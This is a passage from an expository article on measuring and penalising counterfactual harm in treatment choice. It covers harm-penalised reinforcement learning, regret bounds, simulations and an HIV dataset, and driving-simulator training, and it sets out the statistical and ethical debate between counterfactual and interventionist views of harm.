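| Type 1, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Type 1, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.25 |
| Type 2, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |
| Type 2, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6 |

The priority score puts both type 2 groups first, because their best treatment fails only 5% of the time and so can harm at most 5% of them. A policymaker who looked only at the average gain would start with type 1. Suppose each group makes up a sixth of the population, and the remaining third already gets the best treatment. Moving both type 2 groups to their best treatment would raise the overall success rate by 11.7 percentage points and harm at most 1.7% of the population. Moving all four groups would raise it by 27.5 points but could harm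 up to 7.5%.

The example also shows why leapfrogging makes sense when the outcome is success or failure. Moving type 2 people from treatment 0 to treatment 1 would raise their success rate from 55% to 65% and might harm up to 35% of them. Moving them to treatment 2 instead would raise the success rate more, and the maximum share harmed would be much lower because fewer of them would fail on it.

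For outcomes with more than two values, the paper's proof needs two conditions. First, the measure of harm must be subadditive, meaning that a direct move never causes more harm than the total from making the same move in two steps. The harm rate and the harm value both satisfy this, as shown above. Second, the best treatment in each state must stochastically dominate the others, meaning that at least as many people reach any given outcome or better under it as under any other treatment.

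The paper shows what can go wrong without dominance. Suppose everyone is on treatment 0, which gives 70% of people an outcome of 0 and 30% an outcome of 2. Treatment 1 gives everyone 1. Treatment 2 gives 40% of people 0 and 60% of people 2. It has the best average, but it doesn't dominate treatment 1 because it leaves more people below 1.

| Plan | Average outcome | Highest possible harm value |
|---|---|---|
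| Keep everyone on treatment 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Move everyone to treatment 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Move half to treatment 2 at random | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Move two thirds to treatment 2 at random | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Move everyone to treatment 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With a cap of 0.3, the best plan is to move everyone to treatment 1, even though treatment 2 is better on average. Treatment 1 can lower a person's outcome by at most 1, while treatment 2 can lower it by 2.

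The paper also applies the scores to data on 987 patients in I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with ten arms. Success was a pathologic complete response, meaning that doctors found no remaining invasive cancer after treatment. The aim was to identify combinations of treatment and tumour type that investigators might consider dropping, because patients could switch to a better treatment at little risk of harm. Among patients with triple-negative tumours, 19% of the control group responded, compared with 66% of those who received pembrolizumab. This control group ranked first among the combinations to consider dropping, both by average gain and under the assumption that potential outcomes were not negatively correlated. Without that assumption, three combinations shared the top tier.

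These rankings are uncertain. In simulations with groups as small as the real ones, the method found only about half of the combinations that truly belonged in the top three or the top six. The trial also changed the chances of receiving each drug as results came in, so the raw response rates may differ from the rates each drug would have produced in all patients with that tumour type. The paper presents the analysis as an illustration of the scores and warns against using it as clinical advice.

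## What changes when decisions follow one another?

So far, each patient has faced a single choice. But a patient with HIV takes drugs for decades, and the treatment a doctor chooses this month affects the patient's condition when the doctor chooses again next month. A treatment can therefore be worth much more, or much less, than its immediate outcome suggests.

The usual model of such a series in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the doctor sees the patient's state, takes an action and observes an outcome, and the patient moves to a new state. The chance of each new state depends only on the current state and action, and the same rule applies at every step. We score a policy by the expected value of the discounted sum

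Y₀ + γY₁ + γ²Y₂ + …

where Yₜ is the outcome at step t and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, an outcome ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same outcome now, and a steady outcome of 1 per step adds up to 10.

### Four patients and two operations

The four patients in the example from Li and colleagues face the choice between surgery and medication twice. Surgery has the better total at both steps, but each time it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. These are the totals for all four patients, without discounting:

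| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total | Average harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, then surgery | 18 | 12 | 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 18 | 11 | 29 | 1/4 |

Giving up one unit out of 30 halves the harm rate. But the average harm rate does not measure how the harm is spread over people. It would be 1/2 whether surgery harmed the same two patients both times or harmed each patient once.

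All four patients reach the same second state whatever the doctor does at the first step, so she can treat the two steps as separate choices and apply the penalty described earlier to each. She needs a different method when her first choice affects which state the patients reach.

### Learning from penalised outcomes

Li and colleagues start from records of past treatment and choose a reference action, a penalty β and a correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes. Their method then has these steps:

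1. Estimate the harm rate of each action in each state, using the regressions and the copula described earlier.
2. From each recorded outcome, subtract β times the estimated harm rate of the action that the patient received.
3. Pool the records of all patients and all steps. Each record now consists of a state, an action, a penalised outcome and the next state. Divide the records into K batches.
4. On the first batch, fit a regression that predicts the penalised outcome from the state and the action.
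5. On the next batch, add γ times the best prediction for the next state to each penalised outcome, and fit a new regression to these sums. Repeat until the batches run out.
6. In each state, choose the action with the highest prediction from the last regression.

Steps 3 to 6 are a standard algorithm called fitted Q-iteration. Suppose a record has an outcome of 6, the estimated harm rate is 0.2 and β is 5. The target for the first regression is the penalised outcome, 6 − 5 × 0.2 = 5. If that regression predicts 4 for the best action in the next state, the target for the second regression is 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6. Each round extends the prediction one step further ahead.

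Everyone who received the same action in the same state gets the same deduction, because nobody knows which of them the action harmed. Records of the reference action should keep their original outcomes, and a program has to handle them separately, because when ρ is below 1 the normal formula gives any action a harm rate of 1/2 against itself.

The penalty changes only the data, so an analyst can replace fitted Q-iteration with another algorithm that learns from records.

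### How far can the learned policy fall short?

The estimates are never exact, so the learned policy will usually score less than the best one. Let J* be the expected discounted sum of penalised outcomes under the best policy, and Ĵ the same sum under the learned policy. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J* − Ĵ ≤ 4η√d / (λ(1 − γ)²) + 2CκdM log(n) / (λ(1 − γ)³√n) + 2γᴷ(M + β) / (1 − γ)²

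The shortfall on the left is called the regret. On the right, η is the error in the estimated harm rate, n is the number of records, and d is the number of features that describe a state and an action. M is a limit on the size of any outcome, and λ is close to zero if some combinations of features rarely occur in the records. C is a constant. Raising κ makes the bound more likely to hold but looser.

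The term with η comes from misjudging harm. An error of η in the harm rate becomes an error of βη in the penalised outcome, so this term should also grow with β, but the published formula omits that factor. More records reduce η only if the assumed ρ is right. The middle term comes from the limited number of records, and quadrupling them roughly halves it. The last term comes from starting the algorithm with arbitrary predictions, and each round multiplies it by γ.

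The theorem assumes that a weighted sum of the features can represent the predictions exactly in every round. In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a small neural network instead, so the theorem doesn't cover those results.

A learned policy can have small regret and still cause a lot of extra harm. Suppose β is 5 and that, in some state, action a gains 0.99 on average and harms 20% of people. Its penalised gain is −0.01, so the best policy chooses a'. A learned policy that chooses a by mistake scores almost as well, but it harms 20% of people in that state instead of nobody. If many states are this close, the total extra harm can be large even though the regret is tiny.

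The margin condition limits the number of close calls. For a state x, let G(x) be the difference in value between the best action and the next best, where an action's value is the expected discounted sum from taking it now and following the best policy afterwards. The condition is that, for some constants B and m and every t above zero,

Pr(0 < G(X) < t) ≤ B · tᵐ

A larger m means that close calls are rarer. Let H* and Ĥ be the expected discounted sums of the harm rates under the best and the learned policy, and let R be the bound on the regret. Then, with the same high probability,

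|Ĥ − H*| ≤ (2(B + 1)/(1 − γ)) · ((1 − γ)R)^(m/(m + 1))

The proof bounds how often the learned policy chooses wrongly. Mistakes in states where the gap is below t are rare because such states are rare. Every other mistake adds at least t to the regret, so there can be only a few of them if the regret is small. Choosing t to balance these two limits gives the exponent. If m is 1, R has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on excess harm, but if m is very large, R has to fall only to about half.

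This theorem compares the learned policy with the best penalised policy, which may harm many people if β is small. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a low harm rate.

### Harm that comes later

The harm rate at each step compares the outcomes of that step alone. Suppose a drug gives every patient one more unit of health this month than the alternative, but one in five patients loses three units next month as a result. Over the two months, those patients lose two units and everybody else gains one, so the drug harms 20% of patients while adding 0.4 units on average. But the harm rate this month is zero, because everybody gains. The harm rate next month is also zero if no treatment can undo the damage, because every action leads to the same poor outcome for the affected patients.

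The method counts next month's loss only as part of the average, because the loss lowers the later outcomes that fitted Q-iteration adds up. It adds no penalty for that loss, so it will choose this drug however large β is.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An operation might leave every patient two units worse off in the first month and one unit better off in each of the next eleven months. Every patient gains nine units over the year, but the harm rate in the first month is 100%.

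Taking an existing policy as the reference doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison still starts from the patient's current state. If the new policy has brought patients into a bad state where both policies would choose the same drug, the harm rate there is zero, even though the old policy might have kept them out of it.

The baseline for measuring harm can also change over time. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* studies a single change of policy and suggests that regulators could repeat the process as new data and treatments arrive. If each change is compared with the latest policy, a 5% cap on harm applies to each change separately. Ten changes that each made a different 5% of people worse off could leave half the population worse off than under the original policy, even though no single change exceeded the cap. Keeping the original policy as the baseline throughout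 would prevent this.

### Two simulations

Li and colleagues test their method on two artificial populations. In the simpler one, A is 0 or 1, the reference action is 0, and

Yₜ = 0.3 + 0.4Xₜ − 0.6AₜXₜ + noise

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.8Xₜ − 0.2 + 0.3Aₜ + noise

Action 1 therefore changes the immediate outcome by −0.6 times the state and raises the next state by 0.3. Someone in state 0.5 who receives action 1 once and action 0 from then on loses 0.3 at once, but their later states are higher, which adds about 0.39 to their discounted outcomes when γ is 0.9. They end up better off than if they had received action 0 throughout, but the method counts them as harmed. Some of the harm that it avoids in this simulation is therefore a short-term loss that later gains outweigh.

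The results are for 1,000 people over 20 steps, averaged over 100 repetitions. Average harm here measures the size of the immediate loss, not the share of people who lose.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
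| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

A β of 0.1 seems to be a very good tradeoff, since it reduces harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. A β of 0.5 reduces harm by 66% but also reduces the outcome by a quarter. The May 2026 version of the paper also reports results for different sample sizes, which it labels as β = 0.5, but the results for 1,000 people (2.264 and 0.070) match the row for β = 0.1. Readers who trust the label will think that a strong penalty barely reduces the outcome.

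Over the last three values of β, the outcome falls from 1.712 to 0.981, well below the result of choosing at random, with no reduction in harm. This is puzzling because, with the true harm rate, raising β further should change nothing once it is above about 0.39. Action 1 can never add more than that to later outcomes by raising the next state, so the policy-maker should never use it in a positive state, where it harms everybody. In the other states it harms nobody and incurs no penalty. Errors in the estimated harm rates or in the learned predictions may explain the drop.

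The formula for average harm may explain why harm stops falling at 0.043. As printed, it adds up the loss that action 1 would cause in every state people visit, even where the policy chooses action 0. If Li and colleagues used this formula, average harm would stay above zero under any policy that ever let people reach a positive state.

In the other simulation, the outcomes and the transitions follow curves instead of straight lines. A β of 0.6 reduces average harm from 0.096 to 0.067 but the outcome only from 3.780 to 3.741. A β of 0.9 reduces average harm to 0.035 and the outcome to 3.380.

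Neither simulation tests the problem that makes the harm rate hard to estimate. The random noise in a person's outcome is the same under both actions, so D is the same for everyone in a given state. The harm rate is then either 0 or 1, and the sign of the average effect shows which. A penalty on actions with a negative immediate average effect would have had the same effect without any counterfactual comparison. A better test would include states in which action 1 is better on average but harms some people.

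### The HIV study

Li and colleagues also apply the method to the records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months. They call these real-world data, but the patients are synthetic, from a dataset by Kuo and colleagues. With no penalty, the learned policy has an estimated average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. The treatments in the records have an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%. Each cell below gives the outcome and the harm rate with a penalty:

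| β | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.32, 12.2% | 5.32, 12.6% | 5.70, 13.0% |
| 5 | 5.11, 8.1% | 5.09, 10.9% | 5.25, 11.3% |
| 7 | 5.10, 6.5% | 4.90, 6.5% | 5.07, 7.7% |

At β = 5 and β = 7, the harm rate is 58% to 76% lower than without a penalty, and the outcome is 13% to 19% lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the treatment strategies are much safer without compromising effectiveness. That is fair if the comparison is with the recorded treatments, but the loss in outcome is substantial compared with the policy that ignores harm.

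We can also compare the policies on the penalised score, which is the outcome minus β times the harm rate. With β = 5 and ρ = 1, the penalised policy scores 5.25 − 5 × 0.113 = 4.68, while the policy that ignores harm scores 6.06 − 5 × 0.268 = 4.72. The policy that ignores harm scores higher in five of the nine cells, including all three with β = 5. This doesn't prove that the algorithm failed, because some of the differences are tiny and the algorithm maximises a discounted sum instead of this monthly average. But a method designed to maximise the penalised score should beat a policy that ignores the penalty in more cells than this.

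Nobody can observe how many of these patients a policy would harm, so Li and colleagues score the policies with the same kind of estimated harm rate they used for the penalty. If the model underestimates the harm of some treatment, the learned policy will tend to choose that treatment, and the evaluation will underestimate the policy's harm too. The reported reduction in harm shows that the algorithm responds to the penalty, but it is weak evidence that fewer patients would be worse off.

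The reported harm rate does not change with ρ for the policy that ignores harm, the recorded treatments, or a policy that chooses at random. If all three rates were calculated at a single ρ, comparing them with the rates of the penalised policies at other values of ρ mixes different assumptions.

The outcome figures have a different weakness. To estimate how a policy would perform, Li and colleagues take the months in which the recorded treatment matches the policy and average the outcomes, giving more weight to treatments that are rare in the records. But the patients reached those months under their recorded treatments. The estimate therefore describes what would happen if the policy were followed for a single month rather than for five years, and it leaves out the delayed effects that are the reason for using reinforcement learning.

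### Comparing whole journeys in a simulator

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, avoid several of these problems by working in driving simulators, where a program can replay the same events with different actions. Their reference is a default policy of braking as hard as possible. From each point on a journey, they compare the worst safety violation still to come under the learned policy, V, with the worst one under braking, V'. Positive numbers are violations, such as driving into an obstacle, and the harm is

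max(0, V − max(0, V'))

If braking would cause a violation of 3 and the learned policy causes one of 5, the harm is 2. If braking would stop the vehicle well clear of the obstacle and the learned policy passes close by without touching it, the harm is zero. The inner maximum means the learned policy doesn't have to keep a greater distance than safety requires.

This definition solves a problem in training. Safe drivers are commonly trained by raising the penalty for violations until the violations stop. If the vehicle sometimes starts so close to a wall that nothing can prevent a crash, the penalty keeps rising and training becomes unstable. The definition measures harm against braking, so an unavoidable crash counts as harm only to the extent that the learned policy makes it worse than braking would.

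The replay uses the same random events, such as road friction, so the simulator supplies both potential outcomes and nobody has to assume a value for ρ. Vaskov and colleagues replay a few steps, then use a learned estimate of what would happen if the vehicle kept braking.

The researchers tested the idea on a rover driving round a U-shaped track with uncertain friction, and on a truck parking its trailer. They tried penalising both the size of the harm and its probability. For comparison, they trained policies that only had to match braking on average from each state, without comparing the two under the same random events. They also compared against an existing method by Roy and colleagues, which penalises the frequency of violations. The success rate is the share of journeys that safely reach the goal, among those starting from points where braking would avoid a violation.

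| What the training penalises | Rover: success | Rover: probability of harm | Truck: success | Truck: probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Average size of violation, compared with braking | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Average probability of violation, compared with braking | 89% | 3% | 92% | 18% |
| Frequency of violations (Roy and colleagues) | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |

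A policy trained to avoid harm has the best results in each environment, but not always by much. For the rover, penalising the size of harm was no better than penalising the average size of violations, so replaying the same random events added nothing there. For the truck, penalising harm reduced its probability from 14% to 11%, and the policy also had fewer and less severe violations than the others. The published tables don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

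Which version of the penalty works better also depends on the environment. Vaskov and colleagues explain that in some situations the truck can avoid all harm only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which the learning algorithm rarely hits by trying actions at random. A penalty on the probability of harm gives the algorithm little guidance because it is the same for braking slightly too gently as for not braking at all, whereas a penalty on the size of harm falls with every improvement. The rover can often avoid harm by steering towards the middle of the track, which is much easier for the algorithm to discover.

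Replaying events lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck. The rover's replay lasted only five steps, or two and a half seconds. To do the same for a drug that causes damage after several years, researchers would need a model of how the same patient would fare over those years under each treatment. Researchers could use records to check whether the model correctly predicts the results of each treatment, but not whether it correctly predicts which results would go together in the same patient.

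## Should unobservable harm affect the choice at all?

A doctor who penalises harm gives up some average gain to protect patients whom she usually can't identify, even after treating them. Several statisticians think this is a mistake, even if she can estimate the harm rate well. Others think that a doctor who looks only at averages overlooks something her patients care about.

### Equal survival, different deaths

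The two imaginary treatments from Richens and colleagues make the best case for counting harm. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but treatment 1 kills nobody and treatment 2 kills 20%. These are the results for 100 patients, if treatment 2 is as likely to kill people who would have lived untreated as people who would have died:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without it | 50 | 40 |
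| Live only with it | 30 | 40 |
| Live only without it | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without it | 20 | 10 |
| Survivors | 80 | 80 |

Anyone who looks only at survival must be indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors are not indifferent, because the disease causes the deaths under treatment 1 and the doctor causes them under treatment 2. They cite no study of what doctors prefer, but the intuition is easy to share, because ten of the patients who die under treatment 2 would be alive if the doctor had done nothing.

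Preferring treatment 1 causes no extra deaths here, because the survival rates are equal. If treatment 2 instead cured 82% of patients and killed 18%, its harm rate would be 9%. A doctor with a β above 0.22 would still choose treatment 1, and two more patients in a hundred would die than with treatment 2.

Mueller and Pearl argue from the point of view of the person taking the drug. In their example, 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain for a while. They say everybody would want the drug if it affected nobody's survival. If it saved some people and killed others, they expect patients with mild pain would avoid it, while patients in unbearable pain might take it in the hope of being saved.

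But a patient who doesn't know how she would respond has a 10% risk of death in every case, with or without the drug. If she cares only about surviving and avoiding pain, she should take the drug whichever explanation is true. She has a reason to refuse only if she thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying of the disease.

The argument for using the harm rate to guide research is stronger. In an invented drug trial combined with a survey, the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. If researchers found a marker for the men whom it kills, doctors could withhold it from them, and 70% of all men would survive. The average effect of 28 percentage points doesn't show that such a marker could raise survival by another 21 points. People who reject harm penalties can accept this use of the harm rate, because it shows how many lives a better test could save without counting a death from the drug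 as worse than another death.

### Judging each action by its own results

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They think a doctor should estimate the chance of recovery with and without treatment, given what she knows about the patient, and choose the option with the higher chance. For an outcome such as survival time, she should compare expected utilities. A randomised trial can supply everything she needs for either comparison.

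Dawid and Senn think potential outcomes add nothing, because they treat a patient's pair of potential outcomes like an untested gene. Suppose a gene affects recovery but nobody has tested this patient for it. The doctor could work out the chances of recovery for each version of the gene and average them, weighting each version by how common it is, but this would just give her the overall recovery rates again. She doesn't know which pair of potential outcomes the patient has either, and averaging over all the possible pairs gives the same two recovery rates.

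They also doubt that potential outcomes exist. In their view, there is a fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment only if the present state of the universe fixes its whole future. Even then, the doctor would lack the information to predict the patient's outcome.

Dawid and Senn's ethical objection is that any rule that disagrees with theirs leads to fewer recoveries. Suppose a doctor treats only if the probability of saving a patient is more than three times the probability of killing him, which corresponds to a β of 2. Mueller and Pearl's drug fails this test for men, because it saves 49% of them and kills 21%. If she withholds it from all men, 21% survive instead of 49%. Mueller and Pearl don't propose a weight of three in that paper, but Dawid and Senn say that the pair made a parallel argument with a weight of two in an earlier piece.

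### Harm without counterfactuals

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud offer critics of the harm rate their own definition of harm in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. They call it interventionist harm. Action a does interventionist harm to a patient in state x if

E[U(Y(a), a) | X = x] < E[U(Y(a'), a') | X = x]

where U is a utility that may depend on the action as well as the outcome. If utility is simply the outcome, the condition becomes Δ(x) < 0. The state here contains only features that someone has measured and for which we know which action is better on average. In the transplant family, the operation does no interventionist harm because its average effect is zero in both groups, although it kills six of the twenty relatives who would otherwise have lived.

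Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this definition may be closer to medical practice. A doctor meets the standard of due care if she uses a new treatment that trials have shown to be no worse on average than the old one, even if some of her patients would have done better on the old one. If due care is all that "do no harm" requires, harm in that sense can't mean counterfactual harm. This is a good argument that the doctor is not to blame, but the patient may still have lost something, just as a careful driver can still injure a pedestrian.

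They make a similar point about American malpractice law, under which liability depends on whether a patient would have avoided a bad outcome "but for" the doctor's action. On their reading, the doctor is liable only if it was certain that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. A court can establish this from the risk of death with the treatment and the risk without it, so it doesn't need the joint distribution. If a court accepted a high probability instead of certainty, those two risks would not always be enough to decide the case.

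Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they warn policymakers about the counterfactual one. A patient will almost never learn whether a treatment harmed her in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can directly observe whether a policy that penalises harm achieved its aim. When the data give only a range for the harm rate, the policymaker must also decide whether to use the upper limit, minimise regret or do something else, and these methods can lead to different choices.

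### Where the two sides part

When the outcomes are success and failure, we can identify what the two sides disagree about. Let g be the value of treating someone whom the treatment saves, and l the loss from treating someone whom it kills. Let c₁ be the value of treating someone who would live either way, and c₂ the value of treating someone who would die either way. The last two may be negative, because treatment can be unpleasant.

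If the harm rate is h, the treatment saves a share Δ + h of patients. A share μ' − h live either way and a share 1 − μ − h die either way, where μ and μ' are the survival rates with and without treatment. The expected value of treating is therefore

g(Δ + h) − lh + c₁(μ' − h) + c₂(1 − μ − h)

A trial can measure everything here except h, which is multiplied in total by g − l − c₁ − c₂. The harm rate therefore makes no difference if

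g − l = c₁ + c₂

*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* calls this condition "gain equality". Suppose that a life is worth 1 and that the discomfort of treatment subtracts 0.1 for every patient. Then g is 0.9, l is 1.1, and c₁ and c₂ are both −0.1. Both sides of the equation equal −0.2, so a doctor can take side effects into account without knowing how many patients the treatment kills.

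If she now counts a patient killed as twice as bad as a patient left to die, l rises to 2.1 and the condition fails. Each percentage-point increase in the harm rate lowers the value of treatment by 0.01, even though survival stays the same. Dawid and Senn's comparison with an untested gene no longer works, because averaging over the possible pairs of outcomes doesn't reduce to the two survival rates.

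So both sides make the same choices when gains and losses have equal weight, but may choose differently when losses weigh more. This also holds for the harm value when there are more than two outcomes, because the benefit value minus the harm value always equals the average effect. It doesn't hold for a doctor who counts how many people gain and lose, as in the tuberculosis example.

The remaining question is moral, and more data can't resolve it. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that unequal weights count mistakenly treating a patient as worse than mistakenly failing to treat one. People who think killing is worse than letting die will accept the unequal weights, but people who want as many survivors as possible will not.

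### An exchange about the men

Mueller and Pearl replied to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* in a 2023 commentary, and Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) responded in *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”*. According to the rejoinder, Mueller and Pearl called the counterfactual approach vital for good policy and returned to the invented drug trial. In that example, the harm to men appears only when an analyst adds the survey, so the counterfactual approach seemed able to detect a danger that a comparison of averages misses.

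Sarvet and Stensrud answered that the comparison was unfair, because Mueller and Pearl had used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. The survey also shows what happens to men who would choose the drug and to men who would avoid it. Combining it with the trial gives the average effect in each group:

| Men | Death rate with the drug | Death rate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
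| Would choose the drug | 30% | 100% | −70 points |
| Would avoid the drug | 100% | 30% | +70 points |

The drug does interventionist harm to men who would choose not to take it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and follows his answer, achieves 70% survival without calculating a harm rate or choosing a β. She can decide whom to treat from the two averages, but not from the harm rate of 21%.

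Sarvet and Stensrud also proved a more general result: if an analyst can properly combine a trial and a survey, the combined data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply that treatment is worse on average for people who would choose it or for people who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that detecting harm doesn't require counterfactual logic.

That conclusion is right for outcomes with only two values, such as life and death, but not for outcomes with more. The hypothetical trial of strong antibiotics for tuberculosis proved that at least a third of patients would be worse off, even when the scale made the antibiotics better on average. Detecting harm is also different from deciding what to do about it. If the doctor can't find out what a man would choose, she still has to treat all men or none, even though both analyses have detected harm. Dawid and Senn would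 treat them all, while a doctor with a β above 1.33 would treat none.

Both analyses also depend on combining the two sources of data, which Dawid and Senn doubt is realistic. They cite the TARGET study of patients with osteoarthritis, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The two sets of patients still differed in important ways at the start, and even the patients on lumiracoxib had different results in the two parts of the study. The differences between a trial and a survey would usually be much larger.

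Mueller and Pearl compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help engineers calculate real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud replied that mathematicians have often looked for ways to get the same results without imaginary numbers. Sarvet and Stensrud use counterfactual language themselves, and ask only for care when an analysis based on unobservable pairs of outcomes leads to a different decision.

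### The safer revolver

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) test unequal weights on a choice with an obvious answer. Someone has to play Russian roulette with either the usual gun, which kills with probability 1/6, or a new gun, which kills with probability 1/7. Everybody would rather face the new gun.

Now suppose that a life saved by switching guns scores 0.5 and a life lost scores −1, which corresponds to a β of 1. If the two guns are independent, these are the expected results for 42 players:

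| With the usual gun | With the new gun | Players | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6 | 3 |
| Lives | Dies | 5 | −5 |
| Dies | Dies | 1 | 0 |

The total is −2, or −1/21 per player, so anyone who follows this rule keeps the more dangerous gun, and seven of the 42 players die instead of six. Any β above 0.2 leads to the same choice, so the weight doesn't need to be extreme.

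To keep the principle behind "do no harm" but avoid this result, Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each potential outcome as random for the individual player. Each player's outcome is then a chance of survival, 5/6 with the usual gun and 6/7 with the new one. The doctor compares these two chances before she applies the unequal weights. Every player's chance goes up by 1/42, so switching scores 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84.

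The paradox disappears because Gelman and Mikhaeil average over the chances before weighing the losses. Randomness alone does not remove it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* proves that the possible joint distributions of the two outcomes are the same whether or not people's outcomes remain random after all causes are fixed. The bounds that need no extra assumptions are therefore the same too. In the random models it studies, the chance that a player would die with the new gun and live with the usual one is still 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42.

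Doing so changes what counts as harm, because a player is then harmed only if switching lowers his own chance of survival. This is close to interventionist harm when the state includes every personal fact that affects the outcome, so that only chance remains. But doctors never know all of those facts, so this kind of harm is also hard to observe. Suppose half of patients recover on each of two drugs. If every patient has a 50% chance on both, switching drugs harms nobody in this sense. If each patient's biology fixes the result, switching could harm as many as half of them. A trial that gives each patient one drug once would have the same results in both cases.

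Gelman and Mikhaeil's second example has the same numbers as the roulette. An antidote for an otherwise fatal snakebite fails in the one sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails in the one seventh who have another, unrelated condition. Doctors can't test for either condition and can give only one antidote. Each patient's outcome with either antidote is already fixed, so averaging over chance first changes nothing, and a doctor with a β of 1 still keeps the old antidote.

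Gelman and Mikhaeil think such a preference can sometimes make sense. Changing a treatment may reduce people's control over their own lives, and a society might accept some bad decisions to keep a simple principle. But a patient who doesn't know her genes faces a risk of 1/6 with the old antidote and 1/7 with the new one, like the roulette player. If the doctor could ask every patient beforehand, each would have good reason to choose the new antidote, so refusing to switch doesn't seem to protect anyone.

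In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but the two groups don't differ in any way that matters. Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random too. So the right model depends both on whether the outcomes are really random and on why someone wants to give losses extra weight.

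### Coherence

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 utility theory, two options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes must have the same value. Gelman and Mikhaeil use two lotteries to show how a rule can break this requirement. Lottery A pays $100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Lottery B pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives the player a ticket for another lottery, which pays $100 with probability 0.2. The chance of winning $100 in B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as in A.

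Suppose that $100 has a utility of 1 and that someone dislikes uncertainty enough to take 10% off the value of any lottery. Lottery A is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second ticket in B is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so B as a whole is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.531. B is worth less only because the person discounts the second ticket twice.

A harm penalty breaks the same requirement, because it scores treatments 1 and 2 differently even though 80% of patients survive with each. For someone who cares about harm, that difference is the purpose of the penalty. Gelman and Mikhaeil agree that breaking the requirement doesn't make a rule wrong. But they expect any such rule to either allow a money pump, in which someone pays for a series of trades that leaves them where they began, or lead to absurd choices in some other case.

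If a doctor uses one joint distribution throughout, the penalty rules described earlier can't make her choices form a cycle, so they avoid that kind of money pump. But they still lead to the absurd advice about the revolvers.

### Can the outcome include how someone died?

Perhaps a doctor can account for the difference between treatments 1 and 2 without using counterfactuals, by giving a lower score to deaths after treatment 2. Interventionist utility allows this because it can depend on the action. Suppose survival scores 1, death after treatment 1 scores 0, and death after treatment 2 scores −0.5. Treatment 1 then has an average score of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.7, so the doctor chooses treatment 1.

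This works only if the treatments keep working the same way. Suppose they swap roles, so treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Survival is still 80% for both and the scores are unchanged, so the doctor still chooses treatment 1, even though it is now the one that kills people. Because the survival rates are the same before and after the swap, no other scores for survival and death after each treatment would give the right answer in both cases.

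Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any score based only on the state, the action and the observed outcome, the effects of the actions can change in a way that makes a policy with the best score needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem assumes that the outcome matters enough to the person that the choice between the actions is not settled in advance. It does not show that such a change is likely.

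Richens and colleagues also prove that penalising the harm value never leads to needless harm. But the proof assumes the doctor knows, at least probabilistically, how each patient would respond to every action. If she sees only the survival rates, she can't detect the swap either, and her estimate of the harm will be as out of date as her scores.

A better solution is to record more about each death. If an autopsy can show whether a patient died from a reaction to the drug or from the disease, "killed by the treatment" can be a separate outcome, with a lower utility than "died of the disease". A trial can measure how often each outcome happens, so Dawid and Senn's method can use the distinction. Recording the cause of death would also reveal the swap, because the deaths from treatment would now occur under treatment 1.

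But knowing that treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100 doesn't settle its harm rate, which depends on what would have happened to those 20 without it:

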